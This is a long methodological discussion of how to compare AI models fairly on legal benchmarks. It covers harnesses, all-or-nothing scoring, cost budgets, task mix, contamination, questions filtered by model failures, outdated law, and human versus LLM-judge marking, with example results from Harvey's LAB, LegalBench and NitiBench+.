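The simplest design runs every model in one shared harness, which keeps conditions identical but may not be neutral. RedlineBench, a test of contract negotiation by the legal company Crosby and the data company micro1, originally used different harnesses for different models. Mercor reran it with Claude Code for every model, according to its *Benchmarking methodology*. This removed one confound, but it put GPT and Gemini in a harness that Anthropic built for Claude. An independent harness would be safer, preferably one whose developers have tested it on every model in the comparison.

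The second design gives each model its developer's own harness, which suits a firm choosing between products as sold. The choice of harness can change scores substantially. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Some open-weight models have no harness of their own. For these, the tester can try several harnesses on practice tasks and keep the best, as long as the commercial models get the same number of tries.

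Testing the models both in a shared harness and in their own harnesses costs about twice as much as using one design, but it shows whether the ranking depends on the harness. If Claude beats DeepSeek in both, the reader need not worry that the choice of harness decided the ranking. If the order changes, the tester should publish both results and not average them. *MedicalHarness* (2026) lists what to hold fixed when changing harnesses: the tasks, exact model version, hosting, context window and deadline.

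### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

The largest legal test of agents is the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), published in May 2026 by Harvey, a company that sells AI products to law firms. The public version now has 1,749 tasks across 24 practice areas and in-house contracting, with more than 100,000 marking criteria written by practising lawyers. In each task, the agent receives a client's files and must produce a finished document, such as a memo, a marked-up contract or a court filing. Anyone can download the tasks and Harvey's harness.

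Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, reported Harvey's first scores on a separate, unpublished set of tasks. All the models they named were commercial:

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.8% |

Opus 4.7 was also the most expensive and slowest, at about $50.90 and 22 minutes per task. GPT-5.5 cost about a third as much, and Gemini finished in under six minutes.

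The agents could take six actions: read a file, search the files, execute code, write a draft, check it against the instructions or the files, and edit it. Most runs went from reading to analysis to drafting, and only a minority then checked the draft. Opus 4.7 checked and revised its work unusually often, while GPT-5.5 searched the most. Agents that revised a draft after checking it completed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average, and agents that never reviewed their drafts completed 1.2 points fewer. Reading over 90% of the documents before drafting was associated with a gain of 0.4 points, and making five or more tool calls at once with a loss of 0.5.

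These are correlations across different models, so they don't show that revising causes success. Opus 4.7 revises a lot and is also the strongest model, but it might have scored just as well without revising. Telling the same model to revise in only half its runs would test whether revising improves its scores.

A different model led in each of three groups of practice areas, and Grupen and colleagues conclude that firms should use several models. With pass rates this low, a lead within one group may rest on one or two tasks. The conclusion also suits Harvey, which sells a product built on other companies' models. Harvey announced more than 500 ready-made legal agents in *Built by Lawyers, Tailored by You* (2026) the week it released the benchmark, and it also trains its own legal model. Harvey published the tasks and the harness, which reduces the concern because outsiders can rerun the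 test, and several have.

### A task counts only if every criterion passes

Harvey marks a task as complete only if the agent's work meets every criterion, and gives no partial credit. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) explains that this is because a memo that catches eight of ten serious risks isn't 80% useful, since a risk it missed could sink the deal.

Requiring an agent to meet every criterion gives good work low scores. The acquisition task has 57 criteria. If an agent had a 96% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all 57 about 10% of the time. Raising that chance to 98% would roughly triple the completion rate, to about 32%.

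Real results show the same gap. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a run of 44 models on Harvey's 120 private tasks, Gemini 4 Argon came first. It met 96.3% of the criteria but completed 27.1% of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was less than two percentage points behind on criteria, at 94.6%, but almost 11 behind on tasks, at 16.3%.

The rule is right for a firm that wants to send out work unread, though no firm should do that yet. A lawyer who will check the memo may care more about how many problems remain. The rule also makes the score sensitive to faulty criteria. Harvey has since removed 17 criteria from the private set because no answer could meet them. If each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks would have been impossible to complete. A fair report gives both figures and, ideally, the share of tasks on which the agent missed only one or two criteria.

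### The same tasks in two harnesses

Harvey launched the benchmark without a leaderboard and promised standards for comparing submissions later. Meanwhile, other testers have made their own choices. Vals AI uses Harvey's harness but has repaired faults that could make a model fail a whole task for reasons unrelated to law. The earlier version failed a run when the text outgrew the context window, while the new one shortens the history instead. The new version also reminds a model that stops without formally finishing, and makes sure that files saved to certain folders reach the markers.

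According to *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's benchmark replaced Harvey's document tools with a plain code tool and required the exact file name. In its first run, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 both completed 7.5% of the tasks, but Opus cost about $8.20 per task and GLM about $1.30. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a rule that a task scores zero if the work contains a false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point.

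| Model | Tasks completed, Vals AI | Tasks completed, Artificial Analysis | Misleading false statements per task, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra goes from fourth of these five to first. The new rule on false statements probably explains much of this, since Astra makes far fewer misleading statements than the others. But it can't explain all of it, because Astra also overtook Qwen4 Max on the percentage of criteria met, which the rule doesn't affect. Qwen4 Max led by 95.7% to 94.6% in Vals AI's run and trailed by 91.2% to 93.8% in Artificial Analysis' run. The harness, the markers and the effort settings may all have contributed, and two runs aren't enough to separate their effects.

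The harness also affects the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, cost $25.46 per task in Vals AI's run and $13.67 in Artificial Analysis's, with similar scores of 7.1% and 8.6%.

### Similar scores from very different amounts of work

The shared harness in Vals AI's Legal Research Bench lets the agent search and pull passages from documents it has already saved, so it can still use a judgment too long for the context window. Drozdov and colleagues limited each question to three hours and set no limit on steps.

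Claude Opus 4.8 passed 42.9% of the questions and GPT-5.5 passed 40.0%, a gap that could easily be chance. Opus made about 29 tool calls per question and GPT-5.5 about 67, and GPT-5.5 cost two and a half times as much. Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.6 both passed about 15%, though Grok made 24 calls per question and Kimi made 112. On a sample question about a Virginia equipment lease, Kimi made 174 calls and met every criterion on the lawyers' list, but failed because it cited no legal authority.

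More work therefore didn't predict a better score across models, but a given model might still do worse with less time. Kimi, for example, might have scored even lower with 30 calls.

On the Drozdov and colleagues leaderboard of 5 November 2026, which covers 91 models and 208 unpublished questions, the top four are almost level:

| Model | Questions passed | Cost per question | Time per question |
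|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | $8.74 | 52 min |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | $0.59 | 5 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | $6.76 | 31 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | $23.06 | 57 min |
| GLM 5.3 Flash (open-weight) | 45.2% | $0.24 | 51 min |

Gemini leads by one question. Muse Spark matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about a fortieth of the cost. That saving matters far more to a buyer than the order of the top four.

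The three-hour limit may now be too short. In the first set of results, no correct answer took longer than 1.9 hours. But newer models work longer, and one version of Qwen 3.8 Max now averages 2 hours 7 minutes per question, so some of its runs have probably reached the limit.

### Equal steps, equal time or equal cost

Limiting every model to the same number of steps is easy to enforce, but it is hard to justify because models do different amounts of work per step. In the first Legal Research Bench results, Opus 4.8 averaged 2.5 tool calls per step and GPT-5.5 just over one. GPT-5.5 averaged 58 steps per run and Opus averaged 12, so a limit of 50 would have cut off many of GPT-5.5's runs and hardly any of Opus's. A high step limit is still useful for stopping agents that get stuck in a loop.

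Giving each model the same amount of time reflects what matters to a lawyer with a deadline. But speed depends on how fast and how busy the host is, so an open-weight model may lose because it ran on slow machines. A tester should run the models at similar hours, record the host and state what the reported time includes. Vals AI reports the duration of the test, while Artificial Analysis estimates only the time the model spends generating text.

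Equal cost is usually the fairest basis for a purchase, since a firm can spend the same money on a few long runs of an expensive model or many runs of a cheap one. But prices change. In Vals AI's run of Harvey's benchmark, Muse Ember used 9.7 million tokens per task for $0.12, or about a cent per million, compared with about $1.50 per million for Gemini 4 Argon. If Muse Ember's price rose, every equal-cost comparison with it would change even though the model had not. Publishing the token counts, split into new input, reused input and output, lets readers recalculate the costs at current prices.

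The tester should tell every agent about any limit in advance. An agent that isn't told it has 30 minutes may spend 29 of them reading and produce no memo. The rules should also specify whether unfinished drafts get marked. If a run fails because of the host, the tester should restart it.

### A budget that changes the winner

A chart of score against cost shows more than a ranking at one budget. The tester runs each model at several effort levels and plots each result, with average cost per task on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical. Costs vary so widely that each mark on the cost axis should be ten times the last. The tester then removes every point that another point equals or beats on both cost and score, and draws a line through the rest. Vals AI's line for Harvey's benchmark has four models on it: Hy4 Flash (5.4% for $0.06), MiMo V2.6 Flash (13.3% for $0.09), Muse Ember (25.0%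 for $0.12) and Gemini 4 Argon (27.1% for $10.55). Gemini 4 Argon scores 2.1 percentage points higher than Muse Ember and costs $10.43 more per task.

Artificial Analysis' results for two OpenAI models show how the winner can depend on the budget:

| Model and effort | Cost per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | $1.92 | 11.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, medium | $2.49 | 8.1% |
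| GPT-6.2 Astra, high | $3.86 | 13.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extra high | $4.31 | 12.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | $6.35 | 15.0% |

A firm that can spend an average of $3 per task should choose Sol, because the only Astra setting it can afford scores lower. With $5, it should choose Astra at high effort. The medium and extra-high settings aren't worth choosing at any budget, because a cheaper option scores higher than each of them. The budget at which Astra becomes the better choice is approximate, because its lead at high effort is about three tasks out of 120. These budgets are also averages, and a hard limit of $5 on every task would cut off the most expensive runs and might lower Astra's score.

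The same method can compare a commercial model with an open-weight one. In Vals AI's run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 14.2% of the tasks for $0.61 each, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.3% for $7.33 each. If these were the only choices, DeepSeek would win at a budget of $1 per task and Astra would win at $10.

For many firms, the model costs less than the lawyer's time spent checking its work. If that time costs $300 an hour, the $4.43 difference in cost between Sol and Astra at maximum effort pays for less than a minute of checking. The more expensive model therefore costs less overall if it saves the lawyer five minutes of corrections. Few tests measure checking time, and it would be worth adding.

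### Pricing an open-weight model on a firm's own machines

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't pay per token. Its yearly cost is the price of the machines divided by the number of years they will last, plus the yearly cost of electricity, space, maintenance and the staff who keep the system running. Dividing this by the number of tasks per year gives the cost per task.

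Suppose, with invented figures, that a server costs $200,000 and lasts four years, power and space cost $10,000 a year, and staff time costs $40,000 a year. The total is $100,000 a year, which is $10 per task for a firm with 10,000 tasks a year and $1 per task for a firm with 100,000. The server also has to be able to handle that volume. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took about 22 minutes per task in Vals AI's run, so at that speed 100,000 tasks a year would require at least five agents running at once, day and night.

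If a host charges $0.61 per task, the firm would need to run about 164,000 tasks a year before its own server became cheaper. Compared with Gemini 4 Argon at $10.55 per task, it would need to run about 9,500. Most firms that install a model will therefore be paying for confidentiality, and a comparison should show that cost separately instead of attributing it to the model. A tester can give two prices for the open-weight model, one from a named host and one for the firm's own machines at a stated number of tasks per year.

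## Which legal questions give every model a fair chance?

The questions in a legal test can favour one model. A test made up mostly of contract clauses requires different skills from one made up of research memos. One model may have been trained on the questions, or the testers may have picked them because another model failed them. Sometimes the official answer is out of date.

### The mix of tasks

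*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 sources, many of them contributed by lawyers and legal scholars. In a typical task, the model reads one contract clause and decides whether it lets a party audit the other's books. In others, it decides whether a post on a legal advice forum concerns welfare benefits, or whether the Uniform Commercial Code governs the sale of a bicycle. The model chooses between two answers in 112 tasks and writes freely in only seven.

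Nearly three-quarters of the 162 tasks that Guha and colleagues assembled involve interpreting a text supplied to the model, and only five test whether it can recall a legal rule. Two collections, one of commercial contracts and one of merger agreements, supply 72 of the tasks. All the tasks are in English, and most concern American law. The texts are short because most models could process only a few pages when the project began. Guha and colleagues also left out questions on which reasonable lawyers might disagree.

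These proportions can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 90% on interpretation and 70% on everything else, while model B scores 86% and 78%. With LegalBench's mix, A wins by 84.6% to 83.8%. If interpretation made up half the test, B would win by 82% to 80%. A tester should fix the proportions before seeing any scores, and publish the score for each type of task so that firms can recalculate the total for their own mix of work.

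The choice of country matters in the same way. In *NitiBench+*, the Thai test, only five of the 20 open-weight models could recall much Thai law, so a closed-book test on Thai law partly measures how much Thai text each developer used in training. Most LegalBench tasks supply the text, which hides that difference. *NitiBench+* gives its 17 fields of law equal weight, which is neutral but doesn't match any real firm's workload. On open-book scores, Claude Fable 5.1 leads in nine of the fields and Google's Gemini models lead in the other eight.

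### When the top scores bunch together

Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, updated on 1 October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5 first of 149 models with 88.56% and GLM 5.3 twenty-seventh with 84.84%. Consecutive models in the top 27 are about 0.14 points apart on average. GPT-5, released in August 2025, still ranks sixteenth.

Bunching like this doesn't mean that the models are equally good at legal work. Four models on the leaderboard also took the American legal research test by Drozdov and colleagues, with search tools:

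| Model | LegalBench accuracy | Research questions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.40% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.52% | 40.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.74% | About 15% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.46% | About 15% |

Gemini is slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on LegalBench but passes about half as many research questions. The research test requires many steps and has much stricter marking, so the two tests differ in more than difficulty. Still, a firm that chose a research assistant based on the LegalBench ranking could easily choose the wrong one.

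The narrow spread is useful for other decisions. A firm that wants to sort thousands of clauses by type can choose by price, because many models do this about equally well. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 84.28% and costs $0.10 per million input tokens, while Claude Fable 5 scores 88.56% and costs $10. The leaderboard can also help rule out models, since one that scores far below 84% on short questions with clear answers is a poor candidate for harder legal work. But a four-point gap can matter over thousands of clauses. The twenty-seventh model gets 15.2% of the answers wrong, a third more than the first model's 11.4%.

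Some of those mistakes may come from faults in the test. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, examined a LegalBench task on calculating how much tax someone owes. The published marking software deletes the decimal point before reading the number, so it reads $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. Correcting this and a fault in how the software handles zero raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 for each of three models. GPT6 Luna fell from first of the three to last. On a leaderboard that used this software and weighted all 162 tasks equally, the faults would lower a strong model's overall score by about half a point. The reduction would be nearly the same for every strong model, so the faults would affect the highest possible score more than the ranking.

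Other errors hurt one model more than another. In RuleArena Tax, a test based on American tax returns, the program that produced the official answers left out an instruction that one line can't fall below zero. Xiao and Cai corrected the program, which changed 27 of the 300 answers. The correction cut the commercial Claude Haiku 5.5's lead over the open-weight Gemma 4 31B from 14 questions to four.

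### Questions the models have already seen

Anyone can download LegalBench, so its questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. A model trained on a question and its answer may repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. This is called contamination, and it makes a comparison unfair when some models were trained on more of the test than others.

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested whether models had already seen SARA, the American tax questions behind the LegalBench task with the decimal fault. They showed each model an original question among three copies reworded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to pick the original. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90.5% and GPT-4.1 at least 30.8%. This suggests that Gemini had seen much more of SARA than GPT-4.1 had, although a model might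 also pick the original because it reads more naturally than the copies.

The researchers then changed the figures in the cases and the tax rules, and a program calculated the new answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two kinds of question: whether a statement about a tax case is true, and what the exact tax is.

| Model | True or false, original | True or false, altered | Exact tax, original | Exact tax, altered |
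|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99 | 75 | 81 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 98 | 73 | 80 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 85 | 81 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 84 | 42 | 32 |

Llama goes from 14 points behind Gemini on the original true-or-false questions to six ahead on the altered ones. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination substantially inflates the leading models' scores. The exact-tax questions make this less certain. Gemini and GPT-5 lost only six to eight points on them and stayed far ahead, while GPT-4.1 lost ten, despite showing much less sign of having seen the test. GPT-4.1 also gets the exact tax right only a third of the time, so it can't have earned its 84% on the altered true-or-false questions by calculation alone. That score may partly reflect how readily it answers "false". Contamination probably raised some of the original scores, but Llama overtaking Gemini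 on one type of question is weak evidence that Llama is better at tax law.

Evidence from other legal questions is thinner. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reports that six models' accuracy on law questions fell by 19.8 points on average when the wording became less direct. But the study used only about 17 law questions, and the new wording may simply have been harder to follow.

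A question can also contain its own answer. In *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), models label court decisions from registries in five countries. Sometimes the correct label appears in the text, so a model can copy it without understanding the case. To measure this, *Multi-Legal-Bench* retests the same models on the same documents with the label names removed. The models differed widely in how much they had relied on the labels, so such a leak can change a ranking as well as raise every score.

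A model with web access can find the answers during the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. On one old and widely copied exam set, an agent could find the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. When it found one, it was right more than 95% of the time. The overall effect was at most 4% on any of the six tests. But for 60 of 100 sampled questions from another exam, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer.

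Many legal test questions come from real disputes, so a model that can search may find the answer in the published judgment. The search tool in *NitiBench+* avoids this by returning only statutes. A tester who wants models to search the open web can block pages that contain the questions or the judgments behind them. If the record of opened pages shows that a model still found a published answer, the tester should remove that question for all the models so that they take the same test.

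### Unpublished and fresh questions

The usual protection is a held-out test set, which the testers never publish. *NitiBench+* has 500 held-out questions for the ranking, 498 published ones for practice, and 672 in reserve in case the held-out set leaks. The researchers drew the first two sets in the same way, so a model that has seen neither should score about the same on both. For 13 open-weight models, the two scores differed by 0.05 points out of 10 on average and by 0.16 at most. A new model that scored 6.9 on the published questions and 6.2 on the held-out ones would probably have trained on the published set.

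This check works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the split should be random within each field of law. It also can't detect exposure that raises scores on both sets equally. For example, the judgments behind the Thai questions are public even though the questions are not, so a model may have read the court's reasoning in training. Comparing scores on questions from older judgments with scores on questions from judgments issued after training ended would help detect this.

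Test questions are also harder to keep secret with commercial models, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. The tester should use an account whose terms bar the developer from training on what it receives, and should never send the answer key.

Another solution is to use questions newer than the models. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners wrote new questions and reference answers before anyone collected a response. The models could not have seen these questions before, but there were only three. Bar exams provide a larger supply. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses Brazil's bar exam because it takes place three times a year and comes with official marking guidelines.

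An exam is certain to be new only to models trained before it was published. If a tester compares a model from January with one from October on an exam published in May, only the October model can have been trained on it. Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because some exams are harder than others. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which introduces a model for Japanese law, gives the bar exam's pass mark as 93 out of 175 in 2024, 81 in 2025 and 99 in 2026. A model that scored lower in 2025 than in 2024 may just have taken a harder exam. Comparing how much two models' scores change between the same two exams is safer. If one drops by 5 points and the other by 25, difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

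### Questions chosen because models failed them

Testers can make a test harder by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong. Harvey and its partner Snorkel AI did this for a test of research in American case law, looking for realistic problems that leading models couldn't solve even with web search (Toulme, 2026, *Introducing BigLaw Bench*). They counted an answer as unhelpful if it met less than 60% of the marking criteria, since a partly wrong analysis that cites the main cases can still give a lawyer a head start. One problem is whether a company that bought a business has manipulated its results to avoid paying the sellers more.

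This suits Harvey's stated purpose of tracking how models improve and finding ways to help them, but it is a poor basis for ranking the models used as filters against other models. Suppose models A and B would each pass 70 of 100 questions, and the tester keeps the 30 that A failed. If B's failures are unrelated to A's, B will pass about 21 of the 30, scoring 70% to A's 0%. In practice the gap would be smaller, because models tend to fail the same questions and A might pass some on a second attempt. But the bias is always against the filter model. If all the filters are commercial, the test will favor open-weight models. Toulme doesn't name the models Harvey used.

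Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering questions with a model affects the scores of 18 older language models on general reading and reasoning. Filtering lowered every model's score, especially for models built on the same base as the filter. It also made the rankings unstable. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. With the scores bunched near the bottom, a few questions could change the order. The filter also kept an unusually large share of questions on which human annotators disagreed.

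Choosing questions that models failed also tends to select questions with wrong answer keys, because a wrong key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 11.1% of the labels were wrong in a well-known collection of 50,000 photographs, rising to 61% among the photographs that all 66 image-recognition models got wrong. The rate in law may be quite different, but legal tests have faulty keys too, such as the impossible criteria in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark.

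Human review after the filtering seems to help. Guo also examined a published set of hard photographs that a model had filtered before people picked out the clear ones. About 10% of the set's labels were wrong, no more than in the original collection. For a legal test, a lawyer who hasn't seen the official answers should attempt every question that all the models failed. This can remove bad answer keys but not the bias against the filter models, because a good question still enters the test only if those models failed it.

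To deal with that bias, testers can filter the questions with several models from different companies and rank only models that weren't used for filtering. Or they can add a random sample of unfiltered questions and report both scores. If model A trails model B on the filtered questions but ties with it on the random ones, the filter probably caused the gap.

### Questions prepared by a model that takes the test

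*NitiBench+* used Claude models to prepare its questions and then ranked Claude models on them. Claude Opus 5 screened the court decisions and kept challenging ones in which the court had applied at least three important provisions. Claude Fable 5 then extracted the facts, questions, verdict and reasoning, and separated the provisions the court relied on from those it mentioned as background. More than half of the individual questions, such as which provision governs the dispute, are additions to the ones the court answered. The top-ranked model, Claude Fable 5.1, is closely related to the model that did the extraction.

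Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured in *Silencer* how much a model gains from writing its own test. They had seven models write questions and answers in mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with tests written by people. Models did better on their own tests, relative to the other models, by about 10% of the average score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. Most of this advantage came from wrong answers in the answer key, because a model that writes a wrong answer tends to repeat the mistake when it takes the test. The rest came from the choice of topics and the wording.

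The Thai test largely avoids the problem of wrong answers because its official verdicts and reasoning are copied word for word from the judgments. Human annotators also checked every item against the original decision, which should catch invented facts or a verdict matched to the wrong question. But they couldn't check the cases that Opus 5 discarded. The test would favor Claude if Opus 5 tended to discard disputes it misunderstood, and would disadvantage Claude if Opus 5 kept cases that were hard for Claude in particular. Annotators checking for legal accuracy would also have no reason to change a correct summary of the facts written in a style that Claude reads especially well.

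In the language tests by Yuan and colleagues, the bias from topics and wording together was about 1.4% of the average score. For models scoring around 7 out of 10 on the Thai scale, that would be roughly 0.1 points, the size of Claude Fable 5.1's open-book lead over Gemini 4 Carbon. The tasks and models were different, so the true figure could be larger or smaller. A bias of this size could decide first place, but it couldn't explain Claude's 1.39-point lead over the best open-weight model. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), which tested models mainly on translation, similarly concludes that leading models can reliably write tests for open-source ones when the difference in quality is large.

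The researchers could test for the remaining bias by giving Gemini and DeepSeek the same pool of Thai decisions, with the same instructions for selecting cases and preparing questions. They would then test all the models on all three sets of questions. If Claude's lead were larger on its own set than on the other two, the difference would estimate how much Claude gained from preparing the questions. Thai lawyers could also prepare a smaller set from randomly chosen cases, which would show whether all three models shared a bias.

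### When the law has changed since the judgment

A judgment that was a correct answer key when the court gave it can be wrong today if the law has since changed. In 2014, Thailand's Supreme Court refused a woman's claim to a lump sum from her dead sister's social security account because the statute didn't list siblings among the heirs. An amendment in 2015 added them. A model that uses the current statute will answer that the woman can claim, which is right for a new case but wrong for the 2014 one.

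*NitiBench+* reports that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite at least one provision that has since changed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions are mostly recent.

They then measured the effect on scores by having thirteen open-weight models answer all 1,670 questions twice. The prompt included the relevant sections, once in the version in force on the day of the decision and once in the current version.

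| What happened to the law after the decision | Questions | Points lost (out of 10) with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, with a change to the rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The two amended groups together lost 0.25 points. Repealed law had no current text to supply, so its 0.79-point loss came more from having no provision to work from than from reading a wrong one. In both cases, most of the loss came from weaker reasoning. The share of correct verdicts fell by only 1.6 percentage points for amended law and 4.5 for repealed law.

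The stronger models lost more points on repealed law. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 1.35, while the much weaker OpenThai 2.0 Legal lost 0.27. Outdated material therefore makes models look more alike than they are. It hardly changed their ranking here, since only two models in the lower half swapped places. It could affect the ranking more in a closed-book test, because a recently trained model may give the amended rule while an older model gives the outdated rule in the answer key and scores higher.

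Few legal tests could detect any of this. The researchers checked 53 tests from 19 jurisdictions, including LegalBench, and found that 44 have at least some answers that cite statutes. Nine record which version of the statute the answer relies on, and none scores models on whether they use the right version. Checking section numbers isn't enough, because an amended section usually keeps its number. On questions where the rule had changed, the models' citations matched the court's almost as well with the wrong text as with the right one.

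A tester who takes questions from old judgments should put the date in the question and supply or search the law as it stood then. Questions about a client's position today should use current law, and a lawyer should recheck the reference answers before each new round of tests. In the predecessor of *NitiBench+*, 2.3% of the citations on civil and commercial law were out of date after two years, including the one for the minimum age of marriage. A firm that reuses its questions every year, as Allens did, can expect to correct a few each time. It should mark earlier models' saved answers against the law as it stood when the models wrote them.

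## Who should mark the answers, and by what standard?

Which model wins can depend on who marks the answers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context*, a lawyer gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini the highest score. The other marker, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the highest score to Google's own Gemini 2.0 Flash. Testers therefore have to choose markers who can recognise good legal work, and decide what counts as good before they see any scores.

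### What each kind of marker can detect

| Marker | Good at detecting | Likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that matches answers to a key | A wrong option, figure or section number | A correct answer in different words | Almost nothing |
| Law students | Poor structure, unclear writing, obvious gaps | False law that sounds right | Moderate |
| Lawyers | Faulty reasoning, impractical or dangerous advice | Invented citations, unless they look them up | High |
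| An LLM judge (a language model that marks answers) | Points missing compared with a reference answer | Errors that the reference answer doesn't expose | Low |

Matching software works for multiple-choice questions but works poorly for free text. The Bengali study also scored the models on how closely their wording resembled lawyers' replies in a Facebook group. GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini and Llama each came first on at least one of these measures. The lawyers wrote informal comments while the models wrote something closer to legal memos, so the scores are weak evidence of which model got the law right.

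Software can still check the citations in a long answer. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 German public-law exam cases. A program listed the provisions each essay cited and measured the overlap with the official solution. Across the models, this overlap correlated at 0.94 with the marks from LLM judges, although the judges also took citations into account. The program itself needed checking, because a widely used alternative recognises only citations written with the § sign and finds about 21 provisions per solution instead of 52.

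Law students cost less than lawyers, but Hemrajani's student raters had little time to check the law and gave high marks for accuracy. Expert marking is slow. In *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a test based on law exams from the University of Zurich, three legal experts each took about ten hours to mark 50 answers, or 12 minutes per answer. At that pace, one expert would need more than 500 hours to mark one model's answers to all 2,541 open test questions. The researchers spent about $100 to have GPT-4o mark the answers from all the models.

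### How far lawyers agree

The three experts in the Zurich test marked the same answers independently. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.70, and two experts typically differed by almost two points out of ten. Zubaer and colleagues cite research in which many markers graded the same German law exam answers. The lowest and highest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

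Averaging over many answers reduces random disagreement between markers, but it doesn't resolve a real difference of opinion about the standard. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges marked the same 15 answers with the same grading rules and model solutions. The examiners agreed well on ten of the answers. The other five answered a question about a company director's authority, and three of these reached the right result without citing the decisive section. The official rules don't cover that omission. Two examiners treated the answers as good and gave them 6 to 8 out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2.

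None of the 26 LLM judges consistently applied the strict standard. Twenty-two scored in or near the lenient range, three fell in between, and a small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, came closest to the strict examiner. Evaluators usually choose the LLM judge that agrees best with a group of lawyers, which tends to favor the majority's reading. A firm whose partners insist on the decisive section would get a misleading ranking from these judges, however well the judges agreed with each other. The firm should write that requirement into the rubric, the list of marking criteria.

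### Testing an LLM judge against experts

Fan and colleagues checked their LLM judges unusually carefully. Two researchers with doctoral-level legal training wrote the marking instructions and revised them on trial answers. The judges, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, each received the question, the professor's model answer and the answer to be marked. The final score was the lowest of the three.

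To compare this panel with the three experts, the researchers set aside one expert at a time and averaged the other two experts' marks. They then checked whether the panel's mark or the excluded expert's was closer to that average. Compared with each expert in turn, the panel was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each failed this test when marking alone, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it against all three experts.

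This is good evidence that the panel can stand in for one more expert, but the test is easier to pass than it sounds. The experts differed so much that a judge giving every answer 3 out of 10 would also have been closer than the missing expert about half the time. The researchers also tried twelve judges and panels on the same 50 answers before choosing this one, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is. Fifty answers are also too few to show whether the panel treats every developer's models alike.

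The human experts and the LLM judges also had different instructions on extra content. The experts' one-page guide said not to penalise it if it was legally sound, whereas the LLM judges' instructions said to penalise it unless the judge was certain that it was correct and relevant. An LLM judge may therefore deduct marks for a valid argument that the professor left out, where a lawyer would not.

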